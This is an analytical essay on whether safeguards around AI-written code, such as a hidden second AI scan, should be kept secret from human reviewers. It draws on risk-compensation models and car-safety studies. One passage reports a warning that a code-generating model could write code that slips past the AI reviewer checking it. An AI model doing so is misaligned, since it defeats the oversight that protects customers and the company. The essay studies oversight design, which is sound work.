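# Should safety backstops on AI systems be hidden from the people they protect?

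## What a hidden backstop is and why someone might want one

A backstop is a safeguard that stops an error from doing harm after a person or a system has missed it. Software companies use backstops around AI systems that write code. For example, an AI system writes a change to a program, and a programmer checks it for mistakes and approves it. Before the new version goes out to customers, a second AI system scans the change and delays the release if it finds a serious defect. The company has to decide whether to tell the programmer about the second scan.

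A programmer who knows about the scan may read a little faster, reasonably assuming that it will catch whatever they miss. But the scan will miss some defects that a slower reading would have caught, and those will reach customers. A programmer who doesn't know about the scan has no such reason to hurry, so the company might get more protection from the same two checks by keeping the scan secret. Whether it would, and whether it would be right to do so, are separate questions that arise wherever people work alongside an AI system with another safeguard behind them.

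Companies already run something close to this, but openly. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer reads every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code), according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that examine nearly every pull request at the company and post their findings on it for the human reviewer to read. A person still decides whether to approve the change. Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) lists the checks on that code as automated verification, AI review and human approval that depends on the risk of the change.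 The programmers know about all these checks, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Backstops, users and overseers

A household fuse is an everyday backstop that does nothing until someone overloads the circuit. Engineers like to layer safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science on risks from general-purpose AI, describes this "defence in depth" as layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. It compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together substantially reduce the risk of infection although none works perfectly alone.

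Safety layers may not be independent when one of them is a person, because a person's attention can depend on what they know about the other layers. A fuse blows just as quickly in a house with a smoke alarm, but a person who knows about a backstop may be less careful, so adding one can weaken the layer in front of it.

A user is a person who works with an AI system or receives its output. An overseer is a person whose job is to check what an AI system does, such as a code reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In its hospital example, the users are radiologists and emergency doctors who work with an AI tool that highlights suspected bleeding in head scans. The overseers are a senior radiologist, who audits the diagnoses, and safety officers, who watch for changes in the tool's performance over time. One person can hold both roles,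 such as a programmer who asks an AI system for code and then reviews it.

Gaube and colleagues also observe that people increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI. In the code example, the human is no longer the final safeguard, and an overseer who learns this may do the job differently.

### Why people might check less

Risk compensation means taking less care or more risk because one feels better protected. A cook in thick oven gloves may grab a hot tray more casually than a cook with a folded tea towel. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described it as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. Economists speak of moral hazard when shielding someone from a cost encourages that person to take bigger risks. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents,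 applies both ideas to software that can easily undo its own mistakes. A developer who wants speed gains from taking shortcuts, while someone else bears the computing costs and risk of constant undoing.

The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that people undo by changing their behaviour. If a new guard on a machine should prevent ten injuries a year, but workers hurry more because of it and cause three more injuries, the offset is 30%.

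Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call missing what the aid misses an error of omission, and following the aid when it is wrong an error of commission. A driver who follows the satnav onto a closed road has made an error of commission. As an example of inattention, they recount how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried out the company's Autopilot in 2016 and drove past his exits because he was deep in emails and calls. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes similar errors in code review. A reviewer accepts a duplicated routine because the AI system proposed it, or fails to notice that a test is missing because the AI system never wrote one.

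Social loafing means making less effort on a shared task than on the same task done alone. Two friends who proofread the same letter may each read it less closely than they would alone. Sharing the work can cause this even when no machine is involved and neither friend feels protected from anything.

A programmer who skims because a scan comes later could be doing any or all of these things, and a manager watching would have trouble telling which. All of them start with something the programmer knows or sees, which is why people suggest hiding the backstop as a remedy.

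### What a company can hide

A backstop is hidden when someone keeps its existence, coverage, verdict or activation secret from some group of people. The drawbacks of secrecy depend on which of these is hidden.

Hiding the existence of the scan is the most thorough option, because a programmer who has never heard of the scan cannot know what it covers or what it found. But the secret is fragile, since a release that stops for no visible reason reveals it.

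The company can instead announce the scan and say nothing about its coverage. The programmer then knows that some changes are scanned, but not which ones or for what kinds of defect, and so cannot save careful reading for the parts the scan skips. Silence about coverage can mislead, though. Yom-Tov and Cherlow (2020), in *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, discuss search engines that could look for signs of illness in what people type. Someone who knows of such a service may wait for its alert and put off seeing a doctor, even though they never type the queries the screening would need. Yom-Tov and Cherlow suggest that the service warn users when it will probably be unable to screen them.

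A verdict is what a backstop concludes about a particular case, for example "defect found". The programmer can know all about the scan, including its weak spots, without seeing its verdict on a particular change. Blinding means that the company withholds the verdict only until the programmer has judged the change. Schools do the same when a second examiner marks an essay without seeing the first examiner's grade.

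Activation is the fact that the backstop has acted. Suppose the scan finds a defect, another AI system repairs it overnight, and the release goes out on time. The programmer never learns that the approval was a mistake. The tools in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* leave more of a trace. A team can use the number of serious findings to block a change from merging into the main code, which the programmer who wrote it is unlikely to miss. When someone asks Claude to fix a problem, the discussion thread records both the request and the repair. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* points out that aviation safety programmes log near-misses even when nobody was harmed, to make the next close call less likely. When a repair is silent, the person who made the mistake can't learn from it in this way.

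### From whom

The programmer in the example doesn't want to let defects through. The only purpose of hiding a scan from someone like that, or from a user who would otherwise double-check a chatbot's answer, is to keep an honest person as careful as before.

When people might try to evade a backstop, the valuable secret is what it covers. A fraudster who knows the sum at which a bank's software holds a transfer will send slightly less. Announcing that the backstop exists does the damage with an honest programmer, but it may even help against a fraudster, just as a sign about speed cameras can slow drivers who do not know where the cameras are. The evader could also be an AI model. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI paper, Trębacz notes that the company's code reviewer and code generator are part of the same model, and warns that models could write code in a way that slips past the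 reviewer.

Auditors and regulators are a third audience, and the argument about relaxing barely applies to them. They do not do the daily checking, so telling them about the scan will not make programmers careless as long as they keep it confidential. A company might still choose not to tell them, to protect a trade secret or to avoid awkward questions about how often the backstop has to act. The law sometimes removes that choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to share information about the risks of general-purpose AI in some cases.

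There is also a practical reason to tell auditors about the scan. An auditor who doesn't know about it may see that few defects reach customers and credit a reviewer who approves everything. That comes close to what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", an arrangement that looks like human control although the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. The paper recommends that organisations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to do the job, but nobody can run that test properly without knowing what else is catching the errors.

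A company can hide a scan from its programmers but disclose it to its auditors, so "hidden" is unclear unless we specify what is hidden and from whom. From here on, the main concern is people who might be less careful if they knew about the backstop. The other groups matter mostly because hiding a backstop from one group can also hide it from another.

### The argument for hiding, and against it

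The basic argument for a hidden backstop is that people cannot become less careful because of protection they don't know about. Howarth (1987), in *Perceived risk and behavioural feedback*, advised designers of safety programmes to change the actual risk as much as possible and the perceived risk as little as possible. According to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, better brakes invite people to drive faster, but shatterproof windscreens do not. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, writing at Science Serving Society, gives the example of protective beams inside car doors, which most road users don't know about. Hedlund, as summarised by Masliah (2018) in *Risk Compensation*, also listed being hard to notice among the reasons a safety measure may not change behaviour. In the code example, the hope is that the programmer will catch as many problems as before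 and the scan will catch additional ones.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody keeps door beams secret. Drivers mostly don't notice them because they don't bother to look them up. A company that hides a scan from its own programmers is dealing with people who know how software gets released and may well ask. Unlike a car maker, the company will at some point have to choose between telling them and misleading them.

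Other objections do not depend on the comparison. The offset may be too small for secrecy to help much. The secret may not last, and programmers who discover it may trust the company less. A reviewer who knows what the scan handles well can spend more time on what it handles badly, and secrecy prevents this. Every scan will sometimes produce a false positive, wrongly flagging or blocking a harmless case, and a programmer who does not know about the scan cannot contest the result. If the scan quietly stops working, fewer people can notice. Withholding only the verdict might keep reviewers alert with fewer drawbacks. Even if hiding the scan worked perfectly, people may have a claim to know about the safeguards around them, or to be asked for their consent.

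## How knowing about protection changes the care people take: a simple model

The economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 paper on car safety rules made offsetting behaviour famous, wrote in Chicago Booth that even his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about how large the response is. A small model of the programmer and the scan shows what the size depends on, and how a backstop that people know about can lead to more harm than no backstop.

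### The programmer's choice

For simplicity, suppose that every change contains one serious defect. The programmer chooses a level of care, e, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of finding the defect. At 0, the programmer approves the change without reading it. Care takes e²/2 in time and effort, so each extra bit of care takes more effort than the last, just as a third reading of a page is more tedious than the first.

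The scan catches a missed defect with probability b. Customers suffer harm only if the programmer and the scan both miss the defect, which happens with probability (1 − e)(1 − b).

The programmer counts harm as a loss of size L. This could include embarrassment, a night of repairs and concern for the customers. But the programmer has to choose a level of care without seeing b itself, and so relies on a belief about it, b′. The cost the programmer expects is therefore

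e²/2 + L(1 − e)(1 − b′).

For each unit, a little more care takes e in effort and prevents L(1 − b′) in losses. The programmer stops adding care when e = L(1 − b′).

If L is 0.8 and there is no scan, the programmer chooses care of 0.8 and harm occurs 20% of the time. Suppose the company then adds a scan that catches half of all missed defects, and announces it. Care falls to 0.4, so the programmer misses 60% of defects instead of 20%. The scan catches half of those, so harm rises to 30%. If the company had kept the same scan secret, care would have stayed at 0.8 and harm would have fallen to 10%.

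### When a known backstop backfires

The result changes with the quality of the scan:

| Share of missed defects the scan catches | Care if the scan is known | Harm if known | Harm if hidden | Offset if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no scan) | 0.80 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 25% | 0.60 | 30% | 15% | 300% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 30% | 10% | 200% |
| 75% | 0.20 | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 9% | 2% | 40% |

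A scan the programmer knows about raises harm if it catches less than 75% of missed defects and lowers harm if it catches more. Substituting the programmer's choice of care into the formula for harm gives (1 − b)(1 − 0.8(1 − b)). This equals the original 0.20 at b = 0 and b = 0.75, and is higher in between.

The offset is L(1 − b)/(1 − L), or 4(1 − b) in this example. It shrinks as the scan improves because the programmer has less care left to cut. With a nearly perfect scan, the programmer barely reads the change, but this makes little difference.

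For other values of L, the threshold is 2 − 1/L. If L is 0.5 or less, a known scan never raises harm, because the programmer was already missing at least half of the defects, which leaves less care to lose and more for the scan to catch. At L = 0.9, the scan has to catch more than about 89% of defects to reduce harm. In this model, a known backstop is most likely to increase harm with the most careful people. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, also derived conditions under which people more than undo a safety measure, and found that stronger risk aversion makes the offset relatively larger.

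Hiding the scan is the extreme case of a low b′. Suppose the programmer knows about the 50% scan but thinks it catches just 25%. Care is then 0.6, and harm is the same 20% as with no scan. A programmer who thinks it catches 90% takes almost no care, and harm reaches 46%. This is why Howarth advises changing the actual risk more than the perceived risk.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested the effect of such a belief on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test involved one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, and no people, but it isolates the effect of belief on care, which the argument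 for hiding backstops relies on.

### Who bears the loss

Secrecy looks clearly better so far because we have counted only harm. The programmer's effort is also a downside, and counting it changes the answer.

With no scan, the programmer's effort (0.32) and expected loss (0.16) add up to 0.48. A hidden scan lowers the total to 0.40, because the programmer works just as hard and suffers the loss half as often. A known scan lowers it to 0.32, because the programmer saves 0.24 in effort compared with the hidden scan and accepts only 0.16 more in expected loss. Someone who bears the whole loss is therefore better off knowing about the scan, even though knowing triples the expected loss. By hiding it, the company would make that person work for safety they would rather trade for time.

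This holds well beyond the example. Hoy and Polborn prove in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (2014) that a free improvement in safety always benefits people if nobody's care affects anyone else. In one of their examples, a better treatment reduces the damage from a disease from 10 units to 9. People take fewer precautions and the chance of falling ill rises from 20% to 30%, but each person's total loss, including the effort of precaution, falls from 7 to 6.75.

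In another of their examples, a person's risk depends 30% on their own care and 70% on everyone else's, as it might with an infection. The same improvement in treatment raises each person's total cost from 1.45 to 1.535, because each person gains from taking less care but loses more from everyone else doing the same.

A programmer is closer to this second case, since customers bear much of the loss from a bad release. Let D be the full loss from harm, and suppose the programmer takes only a loss of 0.8 into account. With the 50% scan, the total cost to everyone is 0.32 + 0.1D if the scan is hidden and 0.08 + 0.3D if it is known. Hiding the scan gives the lower total only if D is more than 1.2, which means customers bear more than a third of the full loss. The result is the same if the programmer bears the whole loss but underrates it.

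At D = 1.2, the best level of care is 0.6. A programmer who knows about the scan takes too little care, at 0.4, and one who doesn't know takes too much, at 0.8. The two mistakes are equally harmful. At D = 1.6, when the programmer counts exactly half of the full loss, hiding the scan happens to produce the best level of care. When D is above 2.4, a known 50% scan leaves everyone, taken together, worse off than no scan would.

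Better scans make secrecy harder to justify. If a scan catches 90% of missed defects, hiding it is justified only if D exceeds 4.4, more than five times what the programmer counts. With a scan that good, the programmer's reading adds little protection, so hiding the scan mostly wastes their time.

The company could also deal with the cause directly and make the programmer count more of the loss, perhaps by linking bonuses to defects that reach customers. If D is 1.2 and the programmer counts all of it, care with a known scan is 0.6 and the total cost is 0.42, compared with 0.44 when L is 0.8, whether or not the company hides the scan. In practice, it may be hard to trace a defect to one hurried approval, and a large penalty could make programmers reluctant to approve anything. But where such incentives work, they do better than secrecy without deceiving anyone.

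### How care and the backstop fit together

In the model, the scan is equally likely to catch any defect the programmer misses. Real scans are better at catching some defects than others, and this can matter more than the overall catch rate.

Suppose defects range from easy to hard, and a programmer with care of 0.8 finds the easiest 80%. A hidden scan that catches the easiest 50% prevents no additional harm, because the programmer already finds all of those defects. If the scan is announced, the programmer's effort and expected loss still total 0.48 with careful reading but only 0.40 with approving everything unread. The programmer therefore stops reading, and harm rises from 20% to 50%.

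If the scan instead catches the hardest 50%, a programmer who knows this can stop at care of 0.5, and together they catch everything. Hiding the scan also brings harm to zero, but the programmer wastes effort on defects the scan would have caught. Similarly, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, since people can then direct their checking. People can only do this if they know which tasks the AI does well and which it does badly.

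A safeguard can also make care more worthwhile. Hoy and Polborn suggest that better brakes make attention more useful, because a driver who spots a hazard can now stop in time, while roadside rumble strips make it less important to stay alert. For code, a scan that marks the riskiest lines for the programmer might work like the brakes, while one that silently holds back bad releases is more like the rumble strips. In *A Theoretic Reappraisal of the Offsetting Behavior Hypothesis*, Neill (1993) found that knowing how accidents happen may be enough to be sure that a safety rule lowers the accident rate, even without knowing in detail how consumers behave.

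In the simpler rule from *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003), regulations that reduce the loss per accident increase the harm people do to others, while regulations that reduce the number of accidents decrease it. The scan doesn't fit that rule, because it prevents accidents but, in the example, increases the harm to customers if it is known and catches less than 75% of missed defects. The results probably differ depending on whether the safeguard replaces care or makes it more worthwhile.

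The size of the offset also depends on how checking works. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of not yet having found a defect falls exponentially with time. In his example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a defect that escapes takes up 600 minutes later. A worker who knows the AI's error rate stops checking when the chance that a defect remains has fallen to about 0.85%. The worker stops at the same level whether the AI's drafts are bad or fairly good, so a better AI saves time without reducing the number of errors that escape. The offset is therefore exactly 100%, unless the AI errs less than 0.85% of the time, in which case the worker doesn't check at all.

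If a scan catches half of the defects that escape Lijo's worker, and a caught defect takes none of the worker's time, then an escape takes 300 minutes on average instead of 600. The worker therefore stops checking at about 1.72%, and the scan halves this to 0.86%, almost exactly the rate without a scan. The same scan raises harm by half in the simple model but makes almost no difference here. This result depends on the detection curve, though, as Lijo finds that the escape rate starts to drift if detection follows a different one.

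One result of his model favours hiding backstops. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the extra errors, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven. If keeping people uninformed makes them too cautious, that may be the less harmful mistake. In the simple model, by contrast, too much care is as harmful as too little.

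### When safety leads to more ambitious use

People can respond to a safeguard by attempting more as well as by checking less. In a related model, a company chooses how capable an AI system to deploy. C is what the company gains from the system's capabilities if there is no disaster, S is the amount of work that has gone into making such systems safe, and k is how much better it is to have no system than to have a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−C/S), which falls as the company increases capabilities and rises with safety work. The company maximises (C + k) × exp(−C/S), so its best choice is C = S − k, or no system if S − k is negative.

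When k is 1, a company with S of 1 or less deploys nothing and has no risk of disaster. If S is 2, it deploys a modest system and avoids disaster 61% of the time. If S is 4, it deploys a much more capable system and avoids disaster only 47% of the time. The extra safety work makes disaster more likely, even though the company is acting rationally and prefers the result. Something similar happened with aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the earliest prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes in total.

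The effect of safety work on the chance of a disaster depends heavily on k. If having no system is exactly as bad as a disaster, k is zero, and the chance of avoiding a disaster stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If having no system is worse than a disaster, k is negative, and more safety work makes a disaster less likely.

It also depends on the company always having more to gain by pushing further. If C can't go above 3, the company reaches that limit when S is 4, and further safety work can only help. At S = 8 the chance of avoiding disaster is back up to 69%. An airline is probably near such a limit, because flying more recklessly would save little more than a few minutes. The programmer has a limit too, since care can't fall below zero, which is why a good enough scan reduces harm even when everyone knows about it. So a known safeguard is most likely to backfire when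 fear of harm is still holding people back from something they badly want. People may also take time to respond, so a new safeguard can look more effective in its first months than it will later.

### Choosing a weaker AI instead

A company that can't keep a backstop secret, or doesn't want to, might keep people making an effort by giving them a less reliable AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this would be worthwhile. In their model, an employee and an AI both try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The employee succeeds with a probability equal to their effort. The AI succeeds with probability E, which everyone knows. When the AI picks, the manager gets the full value of the best project. The employee would choose a slightly different project, which gives the manager only a fraction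 α of that value.

If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI fails. With the same squared cost of effort as in the programmer's case, and the employee's reward set to 1, effort is 1 − E. The manager's payoff is then E + α(1 − E)². At α = 0.8, a manager with no AI gets 0.80, and one with an AI that succeeds half the time gets 0.70. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to be worth having. For any α, the threshold is 2 − 1/α, which has the same form as the one for the scan because in both cases a person's effort falls linearly as the machine becomes more reliable.

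The employee has more reason to work if they have the final say and the AI is used when they find nothing. Athey and colleagues call the AI a "backstop" in this arrangement. At α = 0.8, the AI still has to succeed more than 80% of the time to be worth using.

They also consider an "antagonistic" AI, which a company deliberately biases towards projects the employee dislikes. The employee then works harder to avoid being stuck with the AI's choice. The manager should use the best AI available, rather than an antagonistic or unreliable one, if the employee's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality or if the employee's interests are far enough from the manager's.

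Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows how good the AI is, so they do not consider secrecy. In the programmer's case, a company that cares only about reducing harm would rather run no scan than announce the 50% scan, but it would do better still to run that scan secretly. Hiding a safeguard preserves both the protection and people's care, provided that nobody suspects it is there, whereas weakening it restores their care only by reducing the protection.

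The research that Wharton summarises finds that pay can create a similar temptation. As an AI's errors become rarer, a company must pay people more to keep looking for them, so it may prefer a less reliable system that keeps them engaged. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any pay scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work has this problem. For simple schemes, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate.

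Their solution is to plant errors. The company makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. In their worked example, which uses the same e²/2 cost of care, care equals the share of tasks with planted errors multiplied by the bonus. If one task in ten has a planted error and the bonus is 8, care is 0.8 however good the AI becomes. Workers know about the scheme, and the company only has to hide which tasks have planted errors. The errors must look natural, because workers who could recognise them could save their effort for those tasks.

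All these models assume that people can become more careful again whenever they need to, but skill takes longer to recover. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its human checkers in practice. In normal operation, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors with the best automated checker and 86.8% with the weakest. But with the best checker it also stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the organisation with the weakest checker. Hiding the checker from the staff would not prevent this, because the managers who set the training budget know about it. The result depends on the automated checker and skilled people doing overlapping work. Gan and Gan note that some tools make expert judgement more valuable,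 in which case a better tool can be a reason to train people more.

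## What studies of cars, racing and building work found

In the model, the offset ranged from 40% to 300% depending on the quality of the scan, so researchers have to measure its real size. They have done so longest in road safety. Like a programmer with a scan, a driver with better brakes can keep the extra safety or trade some of it for speed.

### Peltzman's claim and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made car manufacturers fit seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972 to test whether these rules had saved lives. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that Peltzman related accident rates before the rules to factors such as alcohol, income,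 speed and youth, then projected the rates forward and compared them with the actual rates.

Peltzman was most confident of his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers drove faster and less carefully because they were less likely to die in a crash, and so put other people at risk. The summary of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, describes the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

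Peltzman inferred drivers' behaviour, rather than observing it, from the gap between the lives the equipment should have saved and the lives it seemed to save. Any error in his projection would therefore look like a change in driving, and his critics concentrated on that projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* objects that he chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. When the critics reconstructed his equations for trends over time, they found them too unstable to use for predictions. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found that the rules had substantially reduced deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting. Garbacz was not hostile to the theory, since he later reported offsetting after seat-belt laws in New Zealand and the United States. Crandall and Graham, whose 1984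 study Vrolix also reviews, extended the data to 1981 and found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved in cars.

Leonard Evans adds in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Science Serving Society, 1991) that drivers could hardly see most of the new equipment, so a large response from them is improbable. If drivers really had cancelled out the benefit of a steering column they never noticed, hiding a safeguard would do nothing to keep people careful. But the later estimates make it more likely that Peltzman's figure was wrong.

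### A measure of the response

Evans writes the relation between expected and actual safety as

actual change = expected change × (1 + f).

The expected change is what engineers predict if everyone behaves as before, and f measures how people respond. Its value is the negative of the offset, so an offset of 30% means f is −0.3.

He and a colleague, Herman, measured this kind of response where two private roads crossed. A driver in a stationary car had to judge the last moment they would pull out in front of an approaching car. The experimenters set the stationary car to accelerate strongly or weakly, and let the driver practise with each setting. Strong acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they kept only 0.13 seconds of the extra margin. This makes f −0.37/0.50, or −0.74.

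Other safety measures cover a wide range:

| f | Effect on safety | Example from Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Improves more than expected | Possibly the 1974 US speed limit, since crash rates also fell on roads it did not cover |
| About 0 | Improves as expected | Protective beams inside car doors |
| Between −1 and 0 | Improves less than expected | Studded tyres |
| −1 | Does not change | Traffic signals, which altered the types of crash but not the total |
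| Below −1 | Gets worse | Painted pedestrian crossings |

Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but were still less likely to skid. By contrast, over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk to each pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. If so, the pedestrians made the same mistake as a programmer who greatly overrates a poor scan.

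### Taxi drivers with better brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner. One German analysis predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. To test the effect in real traffic, Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. Their study, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, used accident records from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving and attitudes collected in 1985 and 1986.

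Vrolix reports that the cabs were identical except that some had anti-lock brakes. Those cabs had slightly more accidents, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and braked hard more often. In a further year of records, the two groups had similar numbers of accidents, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

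Random assignment makes this better evidence than Peltzman's, because reckless drivers couldn't choose the cars with better brakes. Counting only accidents, the offset was about 100%. Evans puts it somewhat lower, because the accidents the brakes seemed to lead to were less severe than the ones they prevented. Taxi drivers may also compensate more than most people, since they can earn more by finishing a trip sooner.

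Studies elsewhere gave mixed results. Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on Oslo's airport road and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds, and those without by 2.8 seconds. They saw no difference in speed, although *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* notes that heavy traffic may have kept drivers from choosing their own speed. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, ran a field test in which people drove a car for one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without, and found no significant difference in how they drove. A month may be too short for drivers who seldom brake hard to learn what the brakes can do.

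Safety features can have disappointing results for reasons other than compensation. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that women and older men had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggests that something about the brakes keeps many people from benefiting, even when they know about them.

For *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Winston, Maheshri and Mannering followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including about 270 who switched to a car with airbags and a similar number who switched to one with anti-lock brakes. They found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But they did not measure speed. Also, only 16 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse, so they could easily have missed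 a real benefit.

### Racing drivers and roofers

Motor racing removes many of the differences in weather, roads and cars that make ordinary accident data hard to interpret. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied race and accident records from NASCAR, the American stock-car series. The records ran from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Sobel and Nesbit found that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. The same pattern appeared among five drivers with long careers, so a change in who was racing probably does not explain it.

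If 2% more reckless driving leads to 2% more accidents, and each accident is 10% less likely to injure someone, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%. The extra accidents offset 18% of the expected reduction. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel said that safer cars would bring more accidents but fewer injuries, and called this "a win-win situation" because fans like to see crashes.

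Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a rule requiring head and neck restraints for drivers led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. The rule also almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, as Econlib quotes from their paper. As in Peltzman's account, the extra risks drivers took also endangered other people.

The offset was larger in Formula One. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties on average. But a racing driver can gain a great deal by going slightly faster. Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the per-mile rate of ordinary drivers, and doubts that the same process governs both groups.

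Building workers have also taken more risks when they had more protection. *Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* (de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes an experiment in which people fitted shingles to a real roof with a 27-degree slope, while a virtual scene made it seem 20 feet up. They worked with three levels of protection, which included guardrails and a system to catch them if they fell. With more protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer in exposed positions, and their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%.

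This does not mean that 55% of the protection was lost, because someone who leans over a guardrail while attached to a rope may still be much safer than someone who works cautiously with neither. Nobody could really fall, so the experiment measured how behaviour changed but not how much of the protection those changes offset. Participants could also see the protection at every level, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved if they had been protected without knowing it.

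### Does it matter whether people notice?

Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. As Vrolix explains them, people must notice the safety measure, be affected by it physically or mentally, have a reason to change their behaviour, and be free to change it. Better brakes meet all four conditions, because a driver feels them at every stop, may want to arrive sooner and can usually choose to speed up. An energy-absorbing steering column doesn't meet the first two, because it does nothing until the car crashes.

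The evidence fits fairly well with the idea that people adjust to safety changes they notice but not to those they don't. Drivers offset some of the safety benefit of studded tyres and anti-lock brakes, both of which they could feel. Evans knew of no case in which road users had measurably responded to a safety change they couldn't notice. This is the best evidence from road safety for hiding a backstop.

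However, brakes and steering columns differ in more than visibility. Brakes help prevent a crash, while the column only makes one less harmful. Evans thinks drivers respond mainly to the chance of something unpleasant, and that death is too remote for most of them to adjust to. If so, drivers might not have changed how they drove even if they had known about the steering column.

Seat belts help separate these explanations because drivers see and feel them, but belts protect only in a crash. Evans puts f for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2, which means almost no offset and perhaps a little extra caution. He suggests that fastening a belt may remind people they could crash. If so, whether people notice a safeguard would matter less than whether it prevents the accident.

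After Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They did not attribute the increases solely to drivers taking more risks because they felt safer. In a more controlled test, Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts with and without belts. People who began without a belt and then put one on drove faster, so drivers may respond more to a change in protection than to the protection itself.

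Airbags also matter only in a crash, and the findings on them are inconsistent. Peterson and colleagues compared American insurance claims from year to year. The introduction of airbags was associated with more injury claims in two of the four comparisons and with no difference in the other two.

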